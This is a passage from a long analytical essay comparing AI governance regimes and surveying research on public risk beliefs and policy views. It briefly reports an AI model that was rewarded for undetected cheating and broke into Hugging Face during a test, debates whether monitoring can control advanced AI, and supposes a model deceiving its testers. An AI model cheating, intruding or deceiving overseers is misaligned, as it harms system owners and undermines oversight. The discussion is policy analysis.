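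Compulsory insurance would partly solve the problem of defendants who can't pay damages. An insurer has money, and it would want to inspect a developer's safety practices before setting a premium. This could work for a $1 billion accident but not for extinction, because no insurer could pay and nobody would be left to claim.

Liability deters a disaster only if the developer expects to be around afterward with something to lose. A court could award extra damages after a near miss, based on what might have happened, but only if a near miss comes before the disaster. Liability therefore suits people who expect AI to cause a series of increasingly serious accidents, but does little for those who expect the first serious failure to be the last. Buterin acknowledges another gap in liability. He thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and they are hard to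 sue.

### Threatening sabotage

In 2025, Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Delaney summarizes the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a great power will fear for its survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, so it will stop the rival by force, perhaps with cyberattacks on data centers or strikes on power supplies. If each side knows this, neither should try to build it alone. The three proposers would add controls to keep AI away from terrorists and investment to keep the United States competitive.

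Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty or trust, but each country must be able to see how far the other has got and to stop it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts both. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. He also argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backward, because the nuclear peace held when neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first.

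Even if deterrence works today, better security could undermine it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that deterrence requires a project's defenses to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a foreign government to spy on and sabotage the project. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett.) *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be a dangerously unstable way to keep the peace.

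Sabotage might still lead to cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that accumulating risks to both sides, such as misaligned or stolen AI, could create the conditions for it. If so, AI's danger could make a treaty easier to reach, provided both governments believe the danger is real.

### Getting there first

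In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for nearly the opposite response. Barnett and Scher draw on his account and an essay by Amodei for one of their scenarios, in which the US government runs a national project to build advanced AI before anyone else and then uses that AI to control AI development worldwide.

Someone can accept a serious chance of extinction and still want this if they believe a rival will build superintelligence anyway. A large lead might then be the best protection available, because the leader could use some of it for safety work. The plan works only if the lead is real, alignment can be solved before the lead runs out, and the government is fit to hold so much power.

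Barnett and Scher think this is too much to ask. They rate the scenario's risks of war, loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule as high, and only its risk of misuse by actors such as terrorists as low. These ratings are their own judgments, and both of them favor a halt. But any supporter would find it hard to answer one of their questions, which is how the project would recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous. People who have told the public that losing the race means subjugation will find it difficult to stop when they are ahead.

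The United States has since followed only a small part of the plan. By August 2026, the government was deciding when companies could release their models, but private companies were still building them.

### Surviving whatever comes

In April 2026, RAND, a US research organization that advises on defense, published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). The paper recommends making the AI industry more resilient, building ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, and keeping as many options open as possible. This strategy involves neither racing to develop AI nor restricting it, and is inspired by measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

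They mainly want to avoid a war set off by the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate everyone else for good. If a government can survive coming second, it has less reason to attack or to rush. This works only if the lead doesn't turn into total dominance overnight. Mazarr, also writing for RAND, defends that assumption. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, with intelligence alone making slow progress in fields like biology, so no single moment would decide everything. He also proposes that the United States formally promise not to attack China's AI projects. The title of another RAND essay gives the opposing view: *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI*.

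People who mainly fear losing control of AI have a more basic objection. A country can survive a rival's breakthrough, but hardening its data centers doesn't help if the superintelligence inside them attacks.

Buterin's main proposal, "d/acc", is also about withstanding attacks, but he distrusts the governments that RAND advises. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as air filters, cheap virus detectors, open-source vaccines and secure software. He worries that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and he thinks government-funded virus research may have caused the Covid pandemic.

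Scher and colleagues reply that attackers will have the advantage with at least some technologies. A new virus may be much easier to release than to stop. Even where defense eventually wins, attackers may be ahead at first.

Buterin took a related objection from AI safety researchers more seriously than any other: superintelligence may be so close that there won't be time to build the defenses. Under that assumption he supports liability. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, even though he dislikes central control. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, and nobody could authorize one device without authorizing all of them.

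### The assumptions side by side

The table shows what would have to be true for each regime to be a good choice. Some entries are inferences, because few of these writers answer all five questions.

| Regime | How soon is superintelligence? | Can alignment be solved in time? | Would rivals comply? | Can governments be trusted with control? | Will warning signs come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
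| **International halt** | Possibly soon, but not before a treaty | Not without a long halt | Yes, with inspection and pressure | Yes, with safeguards | Nobody should count on it |
| **Plan A** | About 2030 without a deal | Probably, with ten more years | Yes, for a decade or two | Yes, if each can inspect the other | Enough to persuade both governments |
| **Licensing** | Late enough to build an agency | Yes, and officials can check | Eventually they must | Yes, more than for most regimes | Yes, in tests before release |
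| **Disclosure and audits first** | Late enough to learn and then act | Still unknown | Not needed at first | With information, at least | Yes |
| **Liability and insurance** | Late enough for accidents to teach lessons | Yes, if developers have reason to try | Not needed for local accidents | Courts more than agencies | Yes, as smaller disasters |
| **Deterrence** | Close enough to frighten rivals | It need not be, while nobody builds it | Only under threat | Yes, with sabotage | Yes, and spies can see them |
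| **National project** | Within the current lead | Yes, before the lead runs out | No | One government can | Yes, or it won't know when to stop |
| **Rideout** | Any date, if progress is gradual | Yes, or failures are survivable | Not needed | Enough to prepare and show restraint | Yes, in small steps |
| **Defensive technology** | Late enough to build defenses | Yes, for AI kept as a tool | Not needed | No | Yes, before an attack too big to stop |

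Changing one answer can move a person to another row. If Scher came to believe that genius-level AIs could safely do alignment research, he would have much less reason to prefer his treaty to Plan A. If Kokotajlo decided that China would never let inspectors in, Plan A would lose the inspections it depends on, and he would have to consider deterrence or a national project, neither of which he likes. Both could keep the same estimate of the danger on the present course.

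### When catastrophe looks certain and close

Extreme beliefs do narrow the choice, as they would for someone who thinks superintelligence will arrive in three years and almost certainly kill everyone. Liability would be no use to her, since nobody would be left to sue or be sued. Disclosure would mostly confirm what she already believes. Defensive technology and Rideout would have to produce, within three years, a defense against something that can outthink every human. A national project would only change which government builds the superintelligence. Licensing could help if the regulator refused every license above some level, but that would be a national ban, which might delay superintelligence by six months. That leaves an international halt, perhaps backed by the threat of sabotage.

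She will also accept risks that other people find reckless. Suppose a halt would remove 30% of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 95%, the halt removes 28.5 percentage points, so she should support it even if it adds 20 points of risk from war or tyranny. If the chance is 10%, the halt removes only three points, far fewer than the 20 it adds. This is why Ngo worried about rules that would satisfy people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80%.

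But much depends on what she is certain of. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Scher and colleagues quote, predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with something like current methods, which leaves the option of not building it. If she is certain only that the present rush will end badly, and thinks ten years of careful work would probably be enough, Plan A is still available. If she thinks everyone will die whatever governments do, then no regime removes any risk, and her belief gives her no reason to support one over another.

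A short deadline also weakens the case for the halt itself. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they would build up to it in stages, beginning with measures to increase transparency and confidence. Three years may not be enough time for those stages. Buterin's off switch would be quicker to use, but only if manufacturers had already put it in the chips. Anyone who expects to want a halt therefore has a strong reason to prepare the means for it early. Barnett and Scher recommend this even to people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary, because governments could use the same monitoring against terrorists.

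Much lower probabilities don't necessarily narrow the choice in the same way. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that only a halt will do. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues more generally that irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies a leader may consider at all, and that national advantage should count only within those limits. That rule probably excludes a reckless race. It favors a halt over Plan A only if Plan A would leave an unacceptable risk, which depends on whether genius-level AIs can be kept under control.

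## Supporting regulation without accepting extinction risk

Most of the AI laws that legislators propose have nothing to do with extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) reports that US state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. In their reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues suspect that this figure counts every bill with the word "AI" in it, and say that the overwhelming majority of the bills are about things like bias, privacy and child pornography. No bill aimed at catastrophic misalignment had become law when they wrote.

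Someone who rejects the risk premise can still have many reasons to regulate AI. But these reasons support different rules, and a few of those rules would interfere with the regulation that people who fear extinction want.

### Present harms

Epic, an American hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

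Nobody needs a view about superintelligence to think that someone independent should test such a tool in a real hospital before doctors rely on it. The same goes for software that scores people for insurance or for their risk of crime or child abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 such applications and found that most use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

People who support regulation because of these harms want rules for particular uses of AI, such as testing in hospitals or checks for bias in hiring. A law about frontier AI would miss nearly all of them, because small systems can cause them too. A formula for scoring insurance customers, for example, can run on a laptop. Bad sepsis predictions, however many there were, would also not justify limiting the size of the models people may train.

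Fraud is similar. Suppose a criminal uses AI to find a company's employee on social media, write her a convincing email and exploit the password she gives away. The model can't distinguish this request for an email from one for a marketing campaign, so a rule that made models refuse harmful requests would either block a lot of ordinary email or let the scam through. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into email filters, browsers and staff training, which already work against human criminals.

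Worries about jobs are harder to turn into a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, though they note that copywriters and translators have already lost a lot of work. They want governments to protect fair labor markets but say little about how. Others would limit where employers and professions may use AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that slowing change can provide useful time but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice. A union leader and Narayanan might therefore agree that extinction risk is a distraction but disagree about most rules on automation.

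### Accountability and market power

Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once cut corners on safety because other people bore most of the harm from accidents and customers couldn't tell a safe firm from a dangerous one. Economists call this a market failure, and it is a standard reason to regulate. A government can set standards and inspect firms, make them pay for the harm they cause, or require labels that tell customers what they are buying.

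Narayanan and Kapoor think light regulation of this sort helped with self-driving cars. Cruise lost its license and fell behind the more careful Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe poor safety caused these failures. Their sample is only four companies, and one of them, Tesla, was still facing lawsuits when they wrote.

Social media went worse. A car crash is easy to blame on the car, but it is very hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone, so the companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety and regulators were slow to act. Liability would do little about AI products whose harms are similarly hard to prove until someone gathered better evidence, which is one reason to make companies disclose how people use their systems and what goes wrong.

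People who worry about corporate power usually want more competition as well as more accountability, and their support for competition puts them in conflict with people who fear extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor favor open models, and several regulators instead of one. If every bank and hospital builds on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing partly because it would leave fewer models to choose from. But someone who thinks the next model might escape human control would much prefer a handful of licensed developers, because they are easier to watch.

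### Catastrophes short of extinction

In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime critics of environmental alarmism are similarly skeptical about AI. They doubt that AI systems act on motives of their own, and they call misalignment an incoherent concept. But they think criminals, terrorists and governments could do terrible damage with AI, and that governments need to account for this.

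A 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, so whether anyone would survive is a poor test of whether to act. This view keeps the risk premise but drops the claim about extinction.

They interpret the Hugging Face break-in as an engineering failure. On their account, OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the company then gave its models impossible tasks in a badly secured test environment with the usual safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits. Even if they are right, the comparison supports some regulation, since aviation authorities regulate where companies may test prototypes. It does little to support a worldwide halt, which is mainly meant to stop a superintelligence that these writers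 don't expect.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor propose addressing catastrophic risks through resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. They assume some attacks and accidents will happen whatever governments do, so they want to limit the damage.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, cites cybersecurity as its main precedent. In its example, 15-year-olds could once take down major shopping sites, but nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Software makers paid people to report bugs, tested their products automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Anyone could download tools that found vulnerabilities far faster than a human could, but these came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

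Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful and expect the AI transition to be rough too, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids. The precedent also has a weakness they don't discuss. A bug-finding tool reports flaws to whoever runs it, whereas the OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face found a way in and used it.

Proposed defenses against biological attacks include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and finding gaps by having trusted experts try to make weapons with AI's help. These measures would work just as well against a terrorist who learned everything from a library.

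In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first strengthens society in general, such as by protecting a free press. The second lays the groundwork for good decisions, with transparency requirements and technical experts in government. The third addresses AI risks directly, through early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They call the policies in these three groups "no regret" and hope that people with very different views of AI will accept them. The fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies too, but cautiously and while preparing to change course.

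The table compares some of these measures, plus licensing, in the two futures.

| Measure | If AI remains a normal technology | If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency and incident reports** | Show which products fail and how | Show how close the danger is |
| **Screening DNA orders** | Stops some attackers, with or without AI | Closes one route to a pandemic |
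| **Technical experts in government** | Better rules for each industry | Officials who can recognize a warning |
| **Open release of models** | More competition and better-equipped defenders | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| **Several competing regulators** | One mistake matters less | Perhaps nobody can order a stop |
| **Licensing developers** | Fewer companies and more shared flaws | Fewer projects to watch |

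Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean attempts to limit who can get powerful AI, including licensing, bans on open models and some export controls. They think these attempts will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Nuclear nonproliferation worked, to the extent it did, because enriched uranium is very hard to get, and they see no similar physical bottleneck in AI. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that treats AI chips as such a bottleneck, at least until better algorithms weaken its limits.

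Narayanan and Kapoor also question the state's authority to act on a high estimate of AI risk. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as this one. Their 2026 essay describes three features that make an intervention "extraordinary": it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable a month later seem to have had all three.

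Alexander and his colleagues reply that the principle would also forbid much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want. Many reasonable people dispute how much AI entrenches discrimination, and rules against such discrimination also restrict freedom. This criticism is fair: the principle can still be a reason to prefer less restrictive rules, but it doesn't justify treating beliefs about superintelligence as the only ones too controversial to legislate on.

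Kapoor and colleagues restated the case for resilience in November 2026, when they launched STABL, a nonprofit that studies how society should adapt to AI. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human institutions will determine how fast it changes anything. They complain that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and that these critics therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience the most neglected defense.

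### The joint essay

Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*. In it, AIs take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

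Carlini then drafted a statement based on his conversations with both sides. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They agree on quite a lot of policy:

- The law should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, and developers should explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
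- Independent auditors should evaluate models during training as well as at the end.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and outside researchers need legal safe harbors.
- Governments should hire people with the technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.

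Both sides also say that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. They think the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good, so they disagree with people who want to keep AI out of workplaces.

Both sides even agree that if companies build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade, AI will not be a normal technology. Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. They disagree about whether companies will do so by then. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also think monitoring and other controls can keep advanced AI safe even if nobody solves alignment, whereas the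 *AI 2027* side expects those controls to fail once AIs become much more capable than people.

Both sides expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, a forecast that now looks wrong. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* recounts. The policies have held up better, because outside audits are no less useful when AI improves faster than expected.

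### Agreeing without the same reasons

Sunstein, the critic of precaution, calls an agreement like this "incompletely theorized". Two judges can agree that a law violates free speech without agreeing on why speech deserves protection. Countries with different religions and ideologies supported the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without settling where rights come from.

Stix and Maas argue that such agreements suit problems that need urgent action but involve disputes nobody can resolve soon. AI policy seems to fit. Legislators can't wait until everyone agrees about superintelligence, and if researchers spend their time attacking one another, officials may start treating them as just another set of interest groups.

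Their evidence is historical. They think a public quarrel about nanotechnology in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field and wasted a chance to influence policy. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses. A few hand-picked cases can't show that unity was decisive, and the treaty also suited both superpowers. Still, the quarrel doesn't seem to have helped anyone.

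An agreement of this kind can run into trouble after it becomes law. Suppose a statute requires companies to report "serious incidents", and a model deceives its testers without hurting anyone. A supporter who worries about misalignment will think the law was meant for exactly this case, while one who worries about faulty products may see nothing to report. A court can't rely on the supporters' intent, because they intended different things. Defining the term in the statute would solve the problem, but the supporters would then need to have some of the argument they hoped to avoid.

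### Where the agreement runs out

Even the shared policies have been hard to pass. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that supposedly easy measures would be very hard in practice. By May 2026 they had still seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or safe harbors. They blame the way the government works, since resilience requires funding from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. In November, however, Mowshowitz reported that the United States had a national policy on nucleic acid screening.

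The two sides stop agreeing when measures are expensive. Carla and Dan, the imaginary supporters of a cheap reporting rule, put its benefit at 0.25% and 0.4% of the loss from a catastrophe, respectively. If added requirements raise the rule's cost to 0.3% of that loss, Dan still supports it but Carla doesn't, even though neither's beliefs have changed.

The joint essay avoids this problem by not specifying how large a developer must be before the rules apply, who pays the auditors, or what happens when a model fails an audit. The last omission is probably the most important. Kokotajlo could see signs that a model was deceiving its auditors as a reason to stop training. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mostly from deployment, so they would be more likely to restrict how people use the model while engineers fixed it.

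Both sides want more research on AI's risks, but that agreement doesn't settle how a government should divide the money. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this research concentrates too much on dangerous capabilities, and they propose, as a healthy compromise, more money for questions that matter if AI is normal. In its reply, the AI Futures Project calls this astonishing. It estimates that papers on concerns like bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, compared with roughly 125 working on alignment and existential risk at all companies combined, though the second figure is a rough guess based on a projection from 2022.

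Alexander and his colleagues call Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies". Their main complaint is that Narayanan and Kapoor would adopt every policy that helps under both views, but would settle the real trade-offs by not worrying much about extinction. In that case, measures with few downsides would pass, but those with serious downsides, which might matter most, would never happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat extinction differently because they consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and researchers could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements settled the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation won't show whether it is coming.

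Alexander and his colleagues reply that forecasters are about as uncertain about nuclear war as they are about AI. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Alexander and his colleagues also recall that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the possibility of a Covid pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. They accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of making the same mistake by treating great uncertainty about a danger as if it were safety.

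The example of asteroid YR4 supports their side. When the chance of impact was 2%, it would have been sensible to start planning to deflect it, even though further observations were likely to make the plan unnecessary. But the accusation is a little unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor never tell governments to ignore misalignment, and they want research on it and early warnings.

Their promise to change course if necessary is less convincing. A government can repeal a reporting rule, but it can't take back an open model once people around the world have copied it. The reply adds that restrictions are harder to tighten when a technology is in many hands, just as sanctions are easier to enforce through a few big banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. But Alexander and his colleagues would concentrate on the big companies, which they expect to reach dangerous capabilities first,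 rather than ban open models and leave those companies alone. In practice, the two sides may therefore disagree less over open models than their theories suggest.

The agreement could extend to costly measures if they were conditional. A legislature could decide now that strict limits will apply if AI begins to automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept this because they would expect the limits to stay unused for a long time. Narayanan also says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks it. Kokotajlo would get limits in the situation he fears most.

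Supporters of regulation would still have to choose a test for when its limits apply. *AI 2027* treats benchmarks such as RE-Bench, which measures how well AIs do AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close automation is. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores reveal little about real work. Kapoor and colleagues prefer to have AI agents carry out open-ended research and ask experts to judge it. In their first results, the reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. A law that relied on benchmarks could therefore impose its limits years before one that relied on expert reviewers.

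## What surveys and experiments show about risk beliefs and policy views

Narayanan and Kokotajlo think about AI policy for a living, so they can agree on a list of measures and say exactly where their agreement stops. Most people have never had to do this. Researchers have run a fair number of surveys and experiments, mostly since 2023, to learn how the public combines beliefs about AI's danger with views about regulation. Some test whether people who think AI is more dangerous want more regulation. Others test whether people's feelings about a policy affect how serious they think the problem is.

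Very few of these studies include questions about extinction. One respondent asked whether AI is "a risk" may think of superintelligence and another of her job, so a finding about risk in general may not hold for the risk premise.

### What people who fear AI want

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked respondents whether AI is an opportunity or a risk for society, from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), and how much they agreed that AI requires regulation.

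Then came a conjoint experiment, a method in which people choose between two packages that differ in several features at once. Here the packages were proposals for regulating AI. A respondent might see these two:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Strengthen people's safety | Strengthen innovation |
| **Who develops the rules** | Technology firms | Government authorities |
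| **Level** | International | National |

The researchers can learn little from one choice, since somebody who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, trust technology firms or like international rules. But a computer mixes the features at random, so over many choices, proposals with a given feature and proposals without it are similar on average in their other features. The researchers can then compare how often people pick each kind. Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

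People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety. Putting government in charge instead of technology firms added only about 3 points, and so did making the rules international.

People who saw AI as mainly a risk preferred safety to innovation by a much larger margin than people who saw it as mainly an opportunity. But perceived risk made much less difference to people's views on who should develop the rules, or on whether the rules should be international. Other attitudes predicted those views better. People who would accept some loss of national sovereignty to solve global problems preferred international rules, while people who wouldn't had almost no preference. People who trusted their government were more in favor of it developing the rules.

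This result fits the bridging premises fairly well. People who fear AI can still disagree about whether government should have the job, because that depends on its effectiveness and authority. The result also counts against the hope that fear will create support for a treaty. A worldwide halt would need both China and the United States, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and American respondents had no clear preference.

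Because the computer assigned the proposals at random, the experiment shows that a safety purpose makes people more likely to choose a proposal. It doesn't show that fear makes people want safety, since respondents' fears weren't randomly assigned and a cautious temperament might produce both the fear and the preference for safety.

Perceived risk had little to do with whether people wanted any regulation at all. Its correlation with agreement that AI requires regulation was 0.11, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in perceived risk account for about 1% of the differences in support. Support also didn't rise steadily with perceived risk. After Lundgren and Tallberg allowed for age, income, country and other attitudes, people who saw AI as mainly a risk scored 0.6 points higher on the seven-point regulation scale than people who saw it as mainly an opportunity,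 while people in the middle scored 0.2 points lower than the opportunity group.

Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulating it. (They rated every proposal highly, so part of this may be a habit of giving high scores.)

A likely explanation is that agreeing to "regulation" commits a person to very little. Someone who loves flying can want aviation rules, and most people who like AI seem to want rules for it too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of another survey, found that 73% of people who called current regulation too strict still supported legal rules for AI. Because nearly everyone says yes when asked about regulation in general, their answers can't be used to distinguish people who fear AI from people who don't.

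### Trust and stricter measures

Fear matters much more for views on slowing or banning AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. They measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. They also asked about slowing AI development and banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centers that could train it, and sentient AI.

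Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and at 0.64 with support for the bans. It remained the strongest predictor after the researchers controlled for trust, age, income, political orientation and other factors.

On a scale where 4 is neutral, respondents on average disagreed very slightly that AI is likely to cause extinction (3.9) but slightly supported banning AI smarter than humans (4.7). These views are consistent, because a person can think extinction is unlikely and still find the chance too high.

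Part of the gap between 0.11 and 0.60 may come from survey design. Bullock and colleagues averaged answers to several similar agree-or-disagree statements, which reduces noise but can inflate a correlation, because some people agree with almost anything. They checked for this problem and found it wasn't severe, though they don't treat the check as conclusive.

The two studies' findings on trust also seem to conflict. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor in technology companies clearly predicted support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government were more likely to support both slowing and banning AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support slowing it.

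Much of the disagreement over government comes from how Bullock and colleagues measured trust. Their score averaged three answers, two of which were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. That is a belief about effectiveness, and people who think regulation would work naturally want more of it. When the researchers used only the question that mentioned trust, the relationship shrank by a third to a half.

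Trust in government is also hard to separate from trust in general. People who trusted government tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and the more people trusted those, the less they supported a slowdown. On its own, trust in government was therefore associated with less support for slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. The relationship turns positive only among people who trust companies and AI equally. Lundgren and Tallberg made a similar adjustment, and their estimate for trust in government was also slightly positive, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The studies may therefore hardly conflict on trust in government.

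On companies, the questions probably explain the difference. Someone who trusts OpenAI can happily agree that AI requires regulation, since light rules would do the company little harm, but a slowdown would stop it from doing what he trusts it to do. In the conjoint experiment, people who trusted technology companies were also less eager to put government in charge. Trust seems to matter less for whether people want rules than for how strict the rules should be and who should make them. (The studies also cover different countries and years, and trusting the government may mean something different in China.)

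### The same policy view with different expectations

Experts and the public have different expectations of AI but give similar answers about regulating it. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center in 2024. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and about 60% of the public worried more that government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far.

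The experts who want regulation may still believe AI poses some danger, since someone can expect AI to be good overall and still think there is a small chance of disaster, as in Jones's models. The experts surveyed were authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences who chose to reply, so they may not represent the whole field. Those who answered "too little" may also have wanted different rules, such as bias audits or a license for every frontier model.

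Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence that government would regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of the experts). At least a fifth of US adults must therefore have feared too little regulation while also expecting the government to regulate badly. Tabarrok thinks government incompetence is a reason to regulate less. But many of these people may expect an incompetent government to write weak rules, in which case it makes sense for them to want more regulation.

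Local politicians show the opposite combination, with similar expectations about AI but different policy views. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about most of AI's likely harms and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of rules and spending to deal with them. The imaginary Ana and Ben likewise agreed about the danger but not about licensing.

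The officials' answers on jobs show that a shared worry doesn't necessarily determine which policy people support. Nearly half (48%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their area. Only 24% thought a universal basic income would be a good response, while 76% liked retraining.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties. These changes are consistent with fear creating support for regulation, but also with a year of news about AI making people gloomier and separately convincing them that government should do something. A pair of surveys can't separate these explanations, and Hatz and colleagues don't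 claim that theirs do.

### What happens when a belief changes

To find out whether a belief causes a policy view, a researcher has to change the belief in a randomly chosen group of people and see whether their policy views change too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does, and a control group read nothing.

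Participants then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100. The text about electricity use made their views of AI's environmental impact 29 points more negative, but raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points. The text about saving energy made views of the impact 21 points more positive and lowered support for regulation by 4 points, though that 4-point drop could be due to chance.

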